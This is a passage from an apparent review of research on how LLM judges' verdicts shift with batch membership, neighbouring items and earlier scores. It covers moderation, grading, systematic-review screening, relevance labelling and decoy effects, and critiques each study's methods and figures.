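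A later experiment estimated the effect of batch membership alone more precisely by having the same five models grade every batch from two random divisions of the items in nine different orders. Membership accounted for 11–22% of the variance, clearly above zero for all ten combinations of model and task. Xie and Alanwar had not fixed a criterion for this experiment in advance, but the results were consistent enough to suggest that membership probably has a small effect of its own.

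### Neighbours' texts and earlier verdicts

The editing probe shows how the other items in a batch affect the verdict on an item. Xie and Alanwar ran it on 200 items per task, placing each one both in the middle and at the end of a batch.

On harm and grading, swapping in another batch's verdicts changed 7–23% of decisions, and swapping in its texts changed 9–26%. The model's earlier verdicts therefore affect its later ones about as much as the texts it has to grade do.

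Swapping both the texts and the verdicts changed 9–22% of judgments, less than either swap alone in seven of the ten combinations of model and task. This is probably because a single swap creates a mismatch between texts and verdicts. Suppose the probability of "correct" is 0.90 with the first batch's texts and verdicts, 0.85 with the second's, and about 0.5 with texts from one batch and verdicts from the other. Then switching to the second batch's texts lowers the probability if the verdicts are from the first batch but raises it if they are from the second, so the texts have no consistent effect on the grade. A pattern like this, with gaps of more than 0.2, appeared in 8.7% of cases. In nearly all of them, the mismatched versions were closer to 0.5, which suggests that mismatches make the model less certain.

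Editing the model's earlier verdicts on the neighbours also changed its decisions. Shuffling those verdicts among the neighbours changed 5–19% of decisions, and lowering them all by one level where possible changed 8–54%. The mildest edit, which replaced each neighbour's verdict with the one the model had given that neighbour alone, changed 2–12%. Some of the batch's influence may therefore come from neighbours whose own verdicts had already shifted, although verdicts that fit their texts may also affect the model's decisions less.

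### A systematic shift as well as scatter

The comparisons so far have been between batches. If batching only made verdicts vary around the one an item gets when judged alone, the variation would mostly cancel out over many batches, and a majority vote would recover that verdict.

Xie and Alanwar tested harm and grading judgments by placing each item in fifteen independent random batches. The verdict from a single batch differed from the verdict on the item alone for 10.9–19.8% of items, and the majority verdict across the fifteen batches differed for 8.4–17.8%. Averaged over models and tasks, taking the majority reduced the disagreement only from 16.0% to 12.6%, so most of it was a consistent difference between judging an item alone and judging it in a batch.

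Most of the shift caused by batching is specific to the item, with some items scoring higher in a batch than in isolation and others lower. Xie and Alanwar tested whether batching makes a model stricter or more lenient overall by moving the threshold so that each model gave as many positive decisions in batches as in isolation. For Gemma-4-E4B and Granite on harm, both of which flag far fewer comments in batches, this removed about half of the disagreement. It removed less elsewhere, and 10.4% of decisions still differed across all models and tasks.

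Those items differ from model to model. In the earlier run on random comments, annotators had recorded which group each comment was aimed at. Gemma-4-E4B flagged 58% of the comments about race when judging them one at a time and 35% in batches, while GLM-4-9B flagged 49% one at a time and 55% in batches. These are point estimates without error margins, but gaps this large would matter to a platform that changed its batch size to save money.

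A batched verdict can be correct even when it differs from the isolated one. When the majority verdict from fifteen batches disagreed with the isolated verdict, the majority matched the human label more than half the time in four of the ten combinations of model and task. The highest rate was 83%.

### Is batching safe?

Pipal and colleagues say yes for batches of 25 to 100 tweets, but they base this on accuracy. They shuffled the tweets once and kept that order throughout, so no tweet appeared in two different batches of the same size. Their design therefore can't show how often moving a tweet to another batch of that size would change its verdict. They have published the raw outputs, though, so anyone could count how often the verdict on a tweet in a batch differs from the verdict on the same tweet alone.

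They also argue that the error from batching is smaller than the disagreement between human coders, which ranged from 6% to 21% in their data. But human disagreement includes every tweet on which two coders differ, while errors that cancel out don't show up in a change in accuracy. It would be fairer to compare human disagreement with the share of decisions that change. In Xie and Alanwar's data, 11–20% of decisions changed when items were batched instead of judged alone, which is about as large as the human disagreement, though the tasks and models were different.

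The other items in a batch may even have helped in one task. When the models sorted tweets into six topics, several became more accurate as the batch grew. Pipal and colleagues suggest that the models can infer from the other tweets what range of topics to expect.

*Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) compared two models' decisions on 6,642 candidate studies from five published software engineering reviews. In a systematic review, reviewers first screen hundreds or thousands of titles and abstracts to decide which studies to include. The models did this screening once with each study alone and once in batches of 20. Depending on the review, batching changed 5.6–26.7% of individual decisions for Llama-3.3-70B and 1.3–14.0% for GPT-5-mini.

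Noise is a more serious concern for GPT-5-mini. Hida and colleagues report a temperature of 0, but Pipal and colleagues say this model only runs at temperature 1, and nobody repeated the calls to measure the variation. When Hida and colleagues added a sentence to the batched prompts stating what share of the studies was relevant, 0.9–9.3% of GPT-5-mini's decisions changed. Some of its batch effect may be the same kind of noise. The added sentence changed none of Llama's 6,642 batched decisions, so noise is unlikely to explain Llama's much larger changes. The batch format might explain some of them, since every comparison was between studies judged in a batch and studies judged alone.

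In one of the five reviews, the summary score improved even though most of the changed decisions got worse. The review had 2,048 candidate studies, of which 71 were relevant. When Llama judged them in batches, it newly included 101 studies, only 29 of them relevant, and dropped 13 relevant ones that it had included before. In total, 29 decisions improved and 85 got worse. F2, the score Hida and colleagues used, still rose from 0.37 to 0.46 because it puts more weight on finding relevant studies than on avoiding irrelevant ones. That priority is sensible for screening, since a human will read the included studies, but not the 13 relevant ones that Llama dropped.

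In the four reviews where 3–17% of the studies were relevant, batching raised the share that Llama included by 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points. In the one review where about half were relevant, the share fell by 25 points. Hida and colleagues suggest that the model may tend towards including an intermediate share of the studies in each batch. This is a guess, because only one review was balanced.

Studies of reranking, where a model judges and reorders search results, have found similar effects. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* that a document's relevance label changes with both the choice and the order of the other documents. Frohmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* that reordering a batch changes decisions but not the quality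 of the ranking.

Some evidence also comes from a closed commercial model that screens Chinese video comments, 16 per request, where Xie and Alanwar first noticed the effect. On two public test sets, batching changed 9.2% and 10.7% of the model's decisions, while rerunning the same batches changed 1.7% and 1.5%. Grouping the comments by topic, at the same batch size, changed 6.7% and 8.7%. Xie and Alanwar are not releasing the data from this study, so others can't check these figures.

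Whether batching is safe therefore depends on the use. A researcher estimating what share of a million tweets mentions a topic can tolerate errors that cancel out, but should check that the overall share doesn't shift, as it did for Gemma-4-E4B. An unchanged accuracy score offers little reassurance to a student or a commenter, because a wrong verdict on their work isn't offset by errors on other people's.

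### Several criteria for one answer

A prompt can also ask several questions about one item. Judges often score an answer against a rubric, a list of criteria such as "tells the user to see a doctor". The judge can check each criterion in a separate prompt or all of them in one.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared the two methods on medical and scientific questions. They used two judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, and treated the majority verdict of three stronger models as correct. Checking all criteria at once lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings, and repeated runs agreed less often in seven of the eight.

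The smaller judge marked more criteria as satisfied when they were batched. The increase appeared at every position in the list but was much larger in the early and middle positions than near the end. GPT-OSS-20B's verdicts changed far less. Part of the difference may come from the instructions, because the prompt for single criteria contains worked examples that the batched prompt shortens or leaves out.

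Zhang and colleagues then used the verdicts as rewards to train other models. This kind of training compares a group of answers to the same question, so the model learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same reward. In the worst case (Qwen3-1.7B trained on science with the smaller judge's verdicts), checking all criteria at once (batching) raised the share of such groups from 2.6% to 33.8%. The effect on the trained models was still modest. Models trained on batched verdicts scored higher in 6 of 16 comparisons, and many of the differences were within the variation between runs. With a larger trained model, each method scored higher in two of four comparisons.

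These results don't carry over directly to batches of student answers. An answer that meets one criterion is more likely to meet a related one, so it may be reasonable for a judge to consider the two criteria together. There is no such reason to consider answers from 25 different students together when each is to be marked against its own reference answer.

### No flagship models

None of these four studies tests a current flagship model. Pipal and colleagues come closest, testing smaller and mid-tier commercial models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, but they report only accuracy. The flip rates come mostly from open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and extrapolating from these rates is risky because the results on model size are mixed. An operator can measure any model's flip rate without human labels by running a sample of items three times, once individually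 and twice in different random batches, and counting the decisions that differ.

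## Do better or worse neighbours push a rating away from them?

To tell whether neighbours push a rating away from them (contrast) or pull it towards them (assimilation), we need to compare an item's ratings among clearly better and clearly worse neighbours. The random batches in the previous section couldn't show this. Psychologists have run such comparisons on people for decades, and one of their theories is precise enough to compare with language models' ratings.

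### Range and rank

In the 1960s, the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed that people rate an item by a compromise between two principles. The *range principle* divides the distance between the lowest and the highest item into equal parts, one for each category of the scale. The *frequency principle* uses every category equally often, so that only an item's rank matters. Range-frequency theory takes a weighted average of the two:

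range score = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

rank score = (rank − 1) / (number of items − 1), with rank 1 for the lowest item

judgment = w × range score + (1 − w) × rank score

In experiments with people, the weight w is usually around 0.5. The judgment lies between 0 and 1, so on a scale from 1 to 7 the rating is 1 plus six times the judgment. This table applies the formula at equal weights to an essay with a quality of 4 in three different sets:

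| Qualities in the set | Range score of the 4 | Rank score of the 4 | Average | Rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 9 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 4.4 |
| 1, 4, 7, 8, 9 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 2.9 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 25 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.4375 | 3.6 |

The first two sets have the same lowest and highest values, so only the essay's rank differs, and its rating is 1.5 points lower in the second. In the third set the essay has the same rank as in the first, but one brilliant neighbour widens the range and lowers the essay's rating by 0.8 points.

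Under both principles, an item's rating depends only on how it compares with the rest of the set. A grader who followed the frequency principle alone would give every class without ties an average of 4, however good the essays were. The effect is weaker in people because they remember items from outside the set. A prompt for a language model usually defines what each level means, so the formula probably overstates the contrast to expect from a model with a clear rubric.

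### The same passages after good and bad ones

Research on search engines produced what appears to be the first demonstration of contrast in a model's ratings. Developers need labels for how well a passage answers a query, and they increasingly ask language models to supply them. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) took ten queries from a public test collection in which people had labelled passages from 0 (unrelated to the query) to 3 (devoted to it, with the exact answer). In each trial they drew four or eight target passages labelled 2, placed them after passages labelled 0 in one prompt and after passages labelled 3 in another, and asked the model to rate every passage on the same 0–3 scale.

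They ran 20 trials per query at temperature zero with four models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o (which they also call GPT-4), and the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Both prompts used the same targets with the same number of passages before them, so the targets' text and position can't explain a difference.

Averaging the published results over the ten queries gives the gaps below. Each is the targets' mean rating after irrelevant passages minus their mean rating after highly relevant ones, so a positive number means contrast. The last row shows the gap that range-frequency theory predicts when range and frequency are weighted equally, using the human labels as values and giving tied passages their average rank.

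| Model | 4 neighbours, 4 targets | 4 neighbours, 8 targets | 8 neighbours, 8 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.39 | 0.02 | −0.05 |
| Range-frequency theory | 2.36 | 2.05 | 2.30 |

These effects are large for a four-level scale. In the most extreme case, GPT-3.5 gave passages on the life cycle of the flea an average rating of 1.84 after eight irrelevant passages and 0.61 after eight highly relevant ones.

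The gaps for the two GPT models are only about a fifth to a third of what the theory predicts, which makes sense if the level definitions keep the ratings from moving much. The pattern across the columns fits the theory better. The theory predicts the smallest gap with eight targets and four neighbours, because the neighbours change the targets' ranks less in that setup, and both GPT models had their smallest gap there. The Llama models didn't follow this pattern. Three setups per model are too few to say that any model rates by range and rank.

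Chen and colleagues' results for Llama 2 70B contradict the claim in their abstract that the effect appeared regardless of the combination and model. With four neighbours and eight targets, the model showed no significant difference overall (p = 0.43). With eight neighbours, it rated the targets slightly higher after relevant passages, which is assimilation, though only just significantly (p = 0.049). The average difference was small because large differences in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The model showed significant assimilation on five queries, significant contrast on two, and no clear difference on three.

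The effect was also absent for most models on one query, which asked for the definition of mechanical ventilation in Medicare, the US health insurance programme. GPT-3.5 rated the targets about the same in every setup. With four neighbours, GPT-4o rated them higher after relevant passages (1.37 against 1.21 with four targets, 1.51 against 1.27 with eight), and it showed contrast only with eight neighbours. On a query about daily life in Thailand, GPT-3.5 again showed no difference with four neighbours.

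Chen and colleagues leave these exceptions to future work. The exceptions may have arisen because the models distinguished little between passages labelled 3 and those labelled 0, which would have left little to contrast the targets with. The models' ratings of the neighbours could show whether this is right, but the published results cover only the targets.

The experiment also lacks a condition in which the model rates a target alone. In the smallest setup, GPT-4o gave the targets 1.67 after irrelevant passages and 1.08 after relevant ones. Without a rating in isolation, we can't tell whether the relevant passages lowered the rating, the irrelevant ones raised it, or both. The human label of 2 can't substitute for that rating, because a model may be stricter than the people who wrote the labels. Still, GPT-4o's ratings were closer to the human label after irrelevant passages in all three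 setups.

People's ratings also shift in both directions on this task. Chen and colleagues named the effect *threshold priming* after a 2013 experiment by Scholer and colleagues, in which human assessors rated later documents higher if they had first seen documents of low relevance. But they also cite Shokouhi and colleagues, who found in 2015 that a highly relevant first document tends to raise the rating of the second. They suggest that something similar may explain the reversal in Llama 2 70B.

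### A follow-up that can't show the direction

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) repeated the design on a larger scale, with 49 queries, targets labelled 1 as well as 2, four batch layouts and ten trials each. They used GPT-3.5 and the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 to test whether giving the model a personality in the prompt reduces threshold priming.

This would have been a valuable replication, but the results don't include the size or direction of the effect without a personality. They include only the number of setups, out of eight, in which each personality had a smaller gap than the default. The gap is an absolute difference, so it doesn't show whether relevant neighbours lower or raise the ratings.

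An absolute difference is also positive when there is no effect. Suppose the neighbours' relevance doesn't matter, but the targets' mean rating varies from batch to batch with a standard deviation of 0.2 because the neighbours differ in other ways. The difference between two such means averages zero, but its absolute value averages 0.23. A personality that made the ratings less variable would shrink this number without reducing any contrast. We therefore can't tell from the follow-up whether the 2024 results hold for Llama 3 or on the additional queries.

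### Fewer acceptances after an acceptance

In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had three newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, each judge the same 30 research proposals in 200 batches. Every batch contained all 30 proposals in a new random order, and the judge accepted or rejected them one after another. Gemini accepted 73.0% of the proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those right after an acceptance.

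Part of this gap, which looks like contrast, could arise without any context effect because no proposal appears twice in a batch. Context has no effect on a judge that always accepts the same 21 proposals and rejects the same nine. After it accepts one, it would accept 20 of the 29 others, or 69.0%. After it rejects one, it would accept 21 of the 29 others, or 72.4%. This judge would therefore show a gap of 3.4 percentage points, about half of Gemini's.

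Li and Ding remove this artefact with a statistical model that gives each proposal a quality of its own:

log-odds of acceptance = quality of the proposal + β × previous verdict + first-slot effect + batch effect

The previous verdict is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, so a negative β means that an acceptance makes the next verdict less likely to be an acceptance. β was clearly negative for all three judges. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the verdicts two and three places back also had negative effects. The statistical model also predicted new data well. In 100 further batches, 34 of 36 observed transition rates (such as the rate of acceptance after a rejection) fell inside its 95% prediction intervals.

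We can't tell from β whether the judge reacts to the previous proposal or to its own verdict on it. Accepted proposals are usually the better ones, so β would be negative if a strong proposal made the next one look worse, or if the judge had a habit of alternating between verdicts. Xie and Alanwar cite a study that found this habit in asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires, who tend to avoid long runs of the same decision.

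### When a third option changes a choice

Contrast can also affect choices. Consider two flats. Flat A has 50 square metres and is 10 minutes from work, while flat B has 70 square metres and is 30 minutes away. A third flat shouldn't change which of the two a person prefers, but in experiments with people it often does. Researchers distinguish four effects, depending on the third flat and on what happens to B:

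| Effect | Third flat | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction | 65 m², 35 minutes (worse than B on both counts, but larger than A) | B gains |
| Repulsion | the same kind of flat | B loses |
| Similarity | 69 m², 29 minutes (almost the same as B) | B loses more than A |
| Compromise | 90 m², 50 minutes (makes B the middle option) | B gains |

The third option is often called a *decoy*. Attraction resembles contrast, since B looks better next to a slightly worse flat. Repulsion resembles assimilation, as if the poor flat made the one most like it look worse too.

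Attraction also conflicts with standard economic models of choice. In these models, each option has a fixed value plus random noise, and the option with the highest total wins. B can beat both A and a decoy only if it would also have beaten A alone, so adding an option can never raise B's chances. This property is called regularity, and *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) points out that it rules out the attraction effect. A language model that shows attraction therefore can't be choosing by fixed values plus noise.

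*A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) tested several GPT models by asking for choice probabilities. The models consistently showed all four effects in the same qualitative form as people. When the researchers mapped when each effect occurs, the models matched people less closely in the details. The models' answers also depended on the set of options when the researchers asked for suggestions or lists of pros and cons.

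The published abstract gives no effect sizes, which matter more than usual here because the same kind of decoy can help an option through attraction or hurt it through repulsion. We therefore learn little from finding both effects in a model until we know which decoys produce which effect. The models differed from people in their maps of where each effect occurs.

Other work on decoys suggests the same, though much of it is second-hand or gives few numbers. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports that Bösch found in 2025 that decoys systematically shift the product choices of agents using a shop's website through its graphical interface. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites Itzhak and colleagues for a decoy effect in models trained to follow instructions, and says decoys shift human choices by 20–30%.

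*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that, in stylised hiring experiments, a slightly worse candidate can make a similar one look better to a model. The paper concludes that this gives applicants an incentive to submit two CVs, one of them as a decoy.

Position and memory can both distort a decoy test, regardless of the decoy's quality. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* also reports that AI shopping agents in a benchmark picked products from the top half of the display 77% of the time. Adding a third option can move the other two, so the experimenter has to rotate all positions. A model may also recognise the puzzle, because decoy examples are common in marketing textbooks. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested attraction and compromise with new products that the models could not have encountered in training.

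### Essays, abusive comments and rare cases

There seem to be no direct tests of contrast in essay grading. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) collected over 100,000 scores from twelve LLM judges, but it compares the judges without varying the neighbouring essays. On a Brazilian exam marked from 0 to 1,000, the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart, though all twelve correlated about equally well with the reference scores (0.47 to 0.56).

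Correlations within a batch would miss contrast for the same reason, since being in a batch of strong essays could lower every essay's score by 50 points without changing their ranking.

Xie and Alanwar describe an earlier experiment in which they placed 144 borderline abusive Chinese comments in batches of 16, with either harmless or harmful neighbours. Batching changed decisions for a closed commercial model and for four of five open ones. The fifth, GLM-4-9B, rarely reached the threshold for flagging, although its probabilities moved. The effect persisted when Xie and Alanwar quoted the judged comment inside the question or removed the phrase "read in context". However, they don't state in their summary whether harmful neighbours made a comment look better or worse, so the result can't be used as evidence for contrast.

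The frequency principle also predicts that a category will widen when clear cases become rare. When blue dots became scarce in a psychology experiment, people started to call purple dots blue. A moderation model with this tendency would flag milder remarks when clearly offensive ones are rare than when they are common.

There doesn't seem to be a direct test of this on language models. The closest is the screening experiment by Hida and colleagues, where batching raised the share of studies that Llama-3.3-70B included in reviews where few were relevant and lowered it in the one balanced review, as the frequency principle predicts. A proper test would keep the borderline studies and the batch size the same and vary the share of clearly relevant studies in each batch.

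### What else looks like contrast

A rating that falls among better neighbours may have several causes, and most of the experiments above leave more than one of them open.

A general shift in ratings is the easiest alternative explanation to exclude. The small judge tested by Zhang and colleagues, for example, marked criteria as met more often when it checked several at once, even criteria that the answer didn't meet. An experimenter who compared an isolated rating only with a rating among poor neighbours could easily mistake such a shift for contrast. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in 2024 by using both good and poor neighbours, since a general shift affects both conditions alike.

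Their design doesn't rule out two explanations for the published gaps that involve no comparison between the passages. The model may have a habit of varying its ratings, so that it writes something lower after four 3s and something higher after four 0s, whatever the passages contain. Or it may have learned that lists for grading usually contain good, middling and bad items, and reserve some grades accordingly.

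Three further conditions would help to separate these explanations. The predictions here are for an essay among better neighbours:

| Explanation | Batch of equally good essays | Instruction says all may deserve the same grade | Model rates the essay first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast with the neighbours' texts | equal ratings | rating still falls | rating still falls |
| Habit of varying the ratings | unequal ratings | rating still falls | rating doesn't fall |
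| Assumption that all grades occur | unequal ratings | rating doesn't fall | rating still falls |

The second condition depends on the model following the instruction, so a rating that still falls is weaker evidence than one that doesn't. The third requires all the essays to be in the prompt before the model starts rating. Xie and Alanwar used this technique with random neighbours, and having the model answer the judged item first changed 6–22% of its decisions on harm and grading. Repeating this with deliberately good and poor neighbours would show whether contrast persists when the model hasn't yet rated any other essay.

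The results on relevance may also reflect a reasonable use of the neighbours. The definitions leave the boundaries between levels vague, and a model that has just read several passages with the exact answer can better judge what deserves a 3. If so, the gap should shrink once the instruction includes an example passage for each level, since the model would then have the standard in advance. The neighbours should also matter less when each item comes with its own reference answer, as in the grading task of Xie and Alanwar.

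Simple repetition can't explain the gaps, because it works in the opposite direction. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a method that uses a model's probabilities to locate the first error in each of several solutions at once. The joint score could become spuriously high when every solution had the same label, regardless of where the errors were. If the models in the relevance experiment had a similar tendency to repeat earlier labels, it would have raised the targets' ratings after a run of 3s and lowered them after a run of 0s. This tendency may have hidden some of the contrast, and with eight neighbours it could even have produced the reversal in Llama 2 70B. This is speculation, but editing the earlier verdicts would test it.

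## Do earlier verdicts and scores pull later ones?

The relevance experiment in the previous section couldn't show whether models react to the passages before the target or to the ratings they have already given those passages. Other studies put earlier verdicts into the prompt on purpose. There is good evidence that an earlier verdict on the same item, as in a second round of grading, affects many models. The evidence that models follow earlier verdicts on other items is much weaker than the main study claims.

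### A low score from an earlier round

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as acceptance. GPT-5.2 had written the texts to be competent but not exceptional, five each for summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. The judges saw every text in the three conditions described earlier: with nothing added, with a note that it was a revision, and with a full record that gave an attempt number and a "prior score". The researchers drew the prior score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it was unrelated to the text, but the prompt presented it as real.

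They ran each condition 100 times at each of four temperatures, which gave 185,271 usable scores from 192,000 calls. The table compares the condition with the full record to the condition with no added information.

| Model | Change in mean score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
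| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.00 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.00 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 |

The intervals show how much the result depends on the choice of texts. They exclude zero for seven of the eight models, though only narrowly for Gemma and the largest Llama. The two positive changes in acceptance are within the margin of error. Changes in score and acceptance needn't agree, because a lower score changes the decision only if it crosses the threshold of 4.

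Many texts scored close to 5 without the record, so almost any disturbance might have lowered their scores. To check this, the researchers looked at the 60 combinations of model and text that averaged between 3.0 and 4.5 in the first condition. The record lowered the scores of 50 of these, and the average drop across all 60 was 0.23 points, so starting near the top of the scale can't explain the whole effect.

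### A pull or a penalty?

These results alone don't show that the number pulls the rating towards itself. All the prior scores were below 4, so a judge that became stricter whenever it saw a record, whatever its score, would produce the same pattern. If the number matters, a prior score of 1 should lower the rating more than a prior score of 3.9.

The researchers tested this with GPT-4.1 on two texts and got different results. For a piece of creative writing, the mean score was 5.00 with nothing added, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with the full record. The size of the prior score made almost no difference. In the model's token probabilities, the chance that the score would begin with a 4 instead of a 5 rose from 0.07 to 1.00 (rounded), whichever number the record contained.

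For a summary about relativity, the mean rating fell from 4.25 to 3.82, and each additional point in the prior score raised the rating by 0.27. On that fitted line, a prior score of 1.0 lowers the rating by about 0.8 points, and a prior score of 3.9 lowers it by about 0.05.

The result for the first text fits a fixed penalty for having a record, which the researchers call a threshold-like response. The result for the second fits a pull towards the recorded score. Two texts can't show which is more common. The record also contains an attempt number, so even the fixed penalty may not come from the score. Showing scores above 4 would help distinguish the two explanations, because a pull would then raise the rating and a penalty wouldn't.

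### What this does to a revision loop

In many systems, one model writes a text, a second model judges it, and the first revises it until the score reaches a threshold. If the software leaves the previous score in the judge's prompt, that score is always below the threshold, because the judge doesn't rescore accepted texts. The penalty from a low earlier score therefore affects only revised texts.

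Suppose a judge accepts 60% of texts in every round. After three rounds, it would still have rejected 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of them. Now suppose the record lowers acceptance by 14.4 points in the second and third rounds, as it did for GPT-4.1. The share becomes 0.4 × 0.544 × 0.544 = 11.8%, almost twice as many. (This treats each round as a fresh draw, although a weak text usually stays weak.)

The penalty also hides improvements. If a revision improves a text by 0.4 points and the record lowers the score by 0.4, the two cancel out and the score stays the same.

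Each lowered score then goes into the next round's record. If the size of a recorded score doesn't affect the next one, this adds nothing to the penalty. If it has as much effect as it did for the relativity summary, a drop of 0.5 points in one round lowers the next score by about 0.13 and the one after that by about 0.04. In either case, the scores wouldn't spiral downwards.

Using an earlier score can be reasonable. Real scores aren't random, and a lightly revised text that earlier got a 3.2 probably still deserves something close to that. A judge with noisy ratings might become more accurate by taking the earlier score into account. But the experiment shows that most of these judges react to an earlier score even when it contains no information.

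### Wrong labels for the same message

The same study provides clearer evidence of a pull in a task that used categories instead of scores. It used 441 messages from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. People had labeled each message compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier had misclassified 222 of them and classified the other 219 correctly.

GPT-4.1 first re-examined the 222 errors. It corrected 48 with no added information, 51 when told that this was a revision, and only 25 when the record included the old wrong label. For the other 219 messages, the researchers chose one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it as the earlier verdict. Accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, while agreement with the chosen label rose from 11.4% to 18.7%. Nearly all of the lost accuracy therefore came from answers shifting to the label in the record. If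 the judge had only become stricter or less reliable, its new errors would have been spread over both wrong labels.

These figures measure the harm from wrong labels, not the overall effect of showing labels. Without labels, GPT-4.1 was right on 48 messages in the first group and 167 in the second, or 49% of all messages. The old classifier was right on 50%, so it would have been reasonable for GPT-4.1 to give its labels some weight. But the experiment included no correct earlier labels, so we don't know how many errors they would have prevented.

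### Verdicts on other items

To test whether verdicts on other items have a similar effect, Temkit compared judgments in a clean conversation with judgments after 5 to 50 previous turns, as described earlier. The twelve models ranged from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The 63 items included code, comments (is this appropriate?) and meals (is this healthy?). In the one-sided histories, 90% of the earlier answers were the same. The test produced 84,088 responses, with ten repeats per condition.

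In 15.3% of cases, a model's most common answer after a history differed from its most common answer in isolation. A case is one combination of model, item, and type and length of history. The rate was 29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals. Random sampling can explain only a small part of this, because in 88% of the cases with enough readable answers, the model had given the same answer every time in isolation.

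The shift was larger for items the model was unsure about. Temkit's bias score, explained below, averaged −0.041 when the isolated answers all agreed and −0.135 when they were most divided. The absolute size of the shift also correlated with uncertainty (0.47), but some of that correlation comes from noise. When a model is evenly split on an item, two sets of ten answers differ by an average of about 18 percentage points by chance.

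The average shift was about the same after five earlier turns as after fifty. No history was shorter than five turns, so we don't know whether one or two would have been enough.

About 7% of the responses, mostly from Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6, contained no clear yes or no, often because the answer was a form of "it depends". Under the two most extreme assumptions about what these responses meant, the standardised average shift would be −0.03 or −0.32 instead of the reported −0.17.

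### Which way do the answers move?

Temkit's main claim is that models shift towards the verdict that prevails in the conversation. Temkit sums this up as "Assimilation, not contrast" in the notes to the released code, which describe an earlier version of the study. But the published figures seem to point the other way for balanced histories, as we saw earlier, and also for histories of mostly "no".

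The study defines the bias score as follows:

bias score = share of the prevailing verdict after the history − share of that verdict in isolation

A positive score therefore means that the model moved towards the history, and a negative score means that it moved away. For balanced histories, where neither verdict prevails, the score counts "no" answers. We can convert each score into a change in the share of "yes":

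| History | Bias score | What the score counts | Change in "yes" (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | "no" answers | +11.3 |
| Balanced | −0.101 | "no" answers | +10.1 |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | "yes" answers | +5.3 |

By this definition, models answered "yes" more often after all three histories, with the largest increase after a history of mostly "no". Temkit reads the negative scores as shifts towards "no", which would be correct if the score counted "yes" answers in every condition. The correct reading therefore depends on which formula produced the numbers.

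Three other results support the stated definition. The first is a list of five comments with the largest shifts for GPT-4.1 Nano. The model called one of them, "This company is terrible and their CEO should be ashamed," inappropriate in all ten trials in isolation and appropriate in all ten after ten turns of mostly "no". Its listed score is −1.00, as the definition requires, whereas a formula that counted "yes" answers would give +1.00. Temkit acknowledges that these five verdicts moved away from the history but treats them as extreme examples of resistance to it.

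The second is the test of token probabilities on code mentioned earlier, in which "yes" became more likely after both kinds of one-sided history. When items were judged alone, the probability of "yes" averaged 0.13 for GPT-4.1 Nano and 0.14 for Llama 3.2 3B. The rise was spread across many items, so it reflects a gradual change in the models' probabilities and not only a few close decisions flipping.

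Finally, the shifts of 30 and 45 points that these two models showed on the same code after 50 balanced turns can't be increases in "no". If the models already answered "no" about 86% of the time in isolation, that share could rise by at most 14 points. (This assumes that the probability of the first token roughly matches the written answers.)

All of this is an interpretation of the published figures. Counting the "no" answers in each condition of the released data could confirm or refute it, since each row includes the type of history and the model's answer.

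If this reading is right, several other findings should be rechecked. Temkit ranks the models by their average bias score and concludes that larger models are usually less biased. But a model that answers "yes" 10 points more often after every history would score −0.10, −0.10 and +0.10. These scores average −0.03, so the model would look almost unbiased. Temkit also calls Qwen3 4B contrarian because its average score is positive, though by the score's definition a positive value means moving towards the history.

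### More lenient, contrasting or better informed?

There are at least three ways to explain why "yes" becomes more common after every kind of history.

Making earlier judgments may make a model more lenient, whatever the verdicts were. That would explain why balanced histories increased "yes" answers almost as much as mostly-"no" histories did, and why the shift was much smaller in the control with factual questions. But leniency alone doesn't explain why mostly-"yes" histories had only about half the effect of balanced ones.

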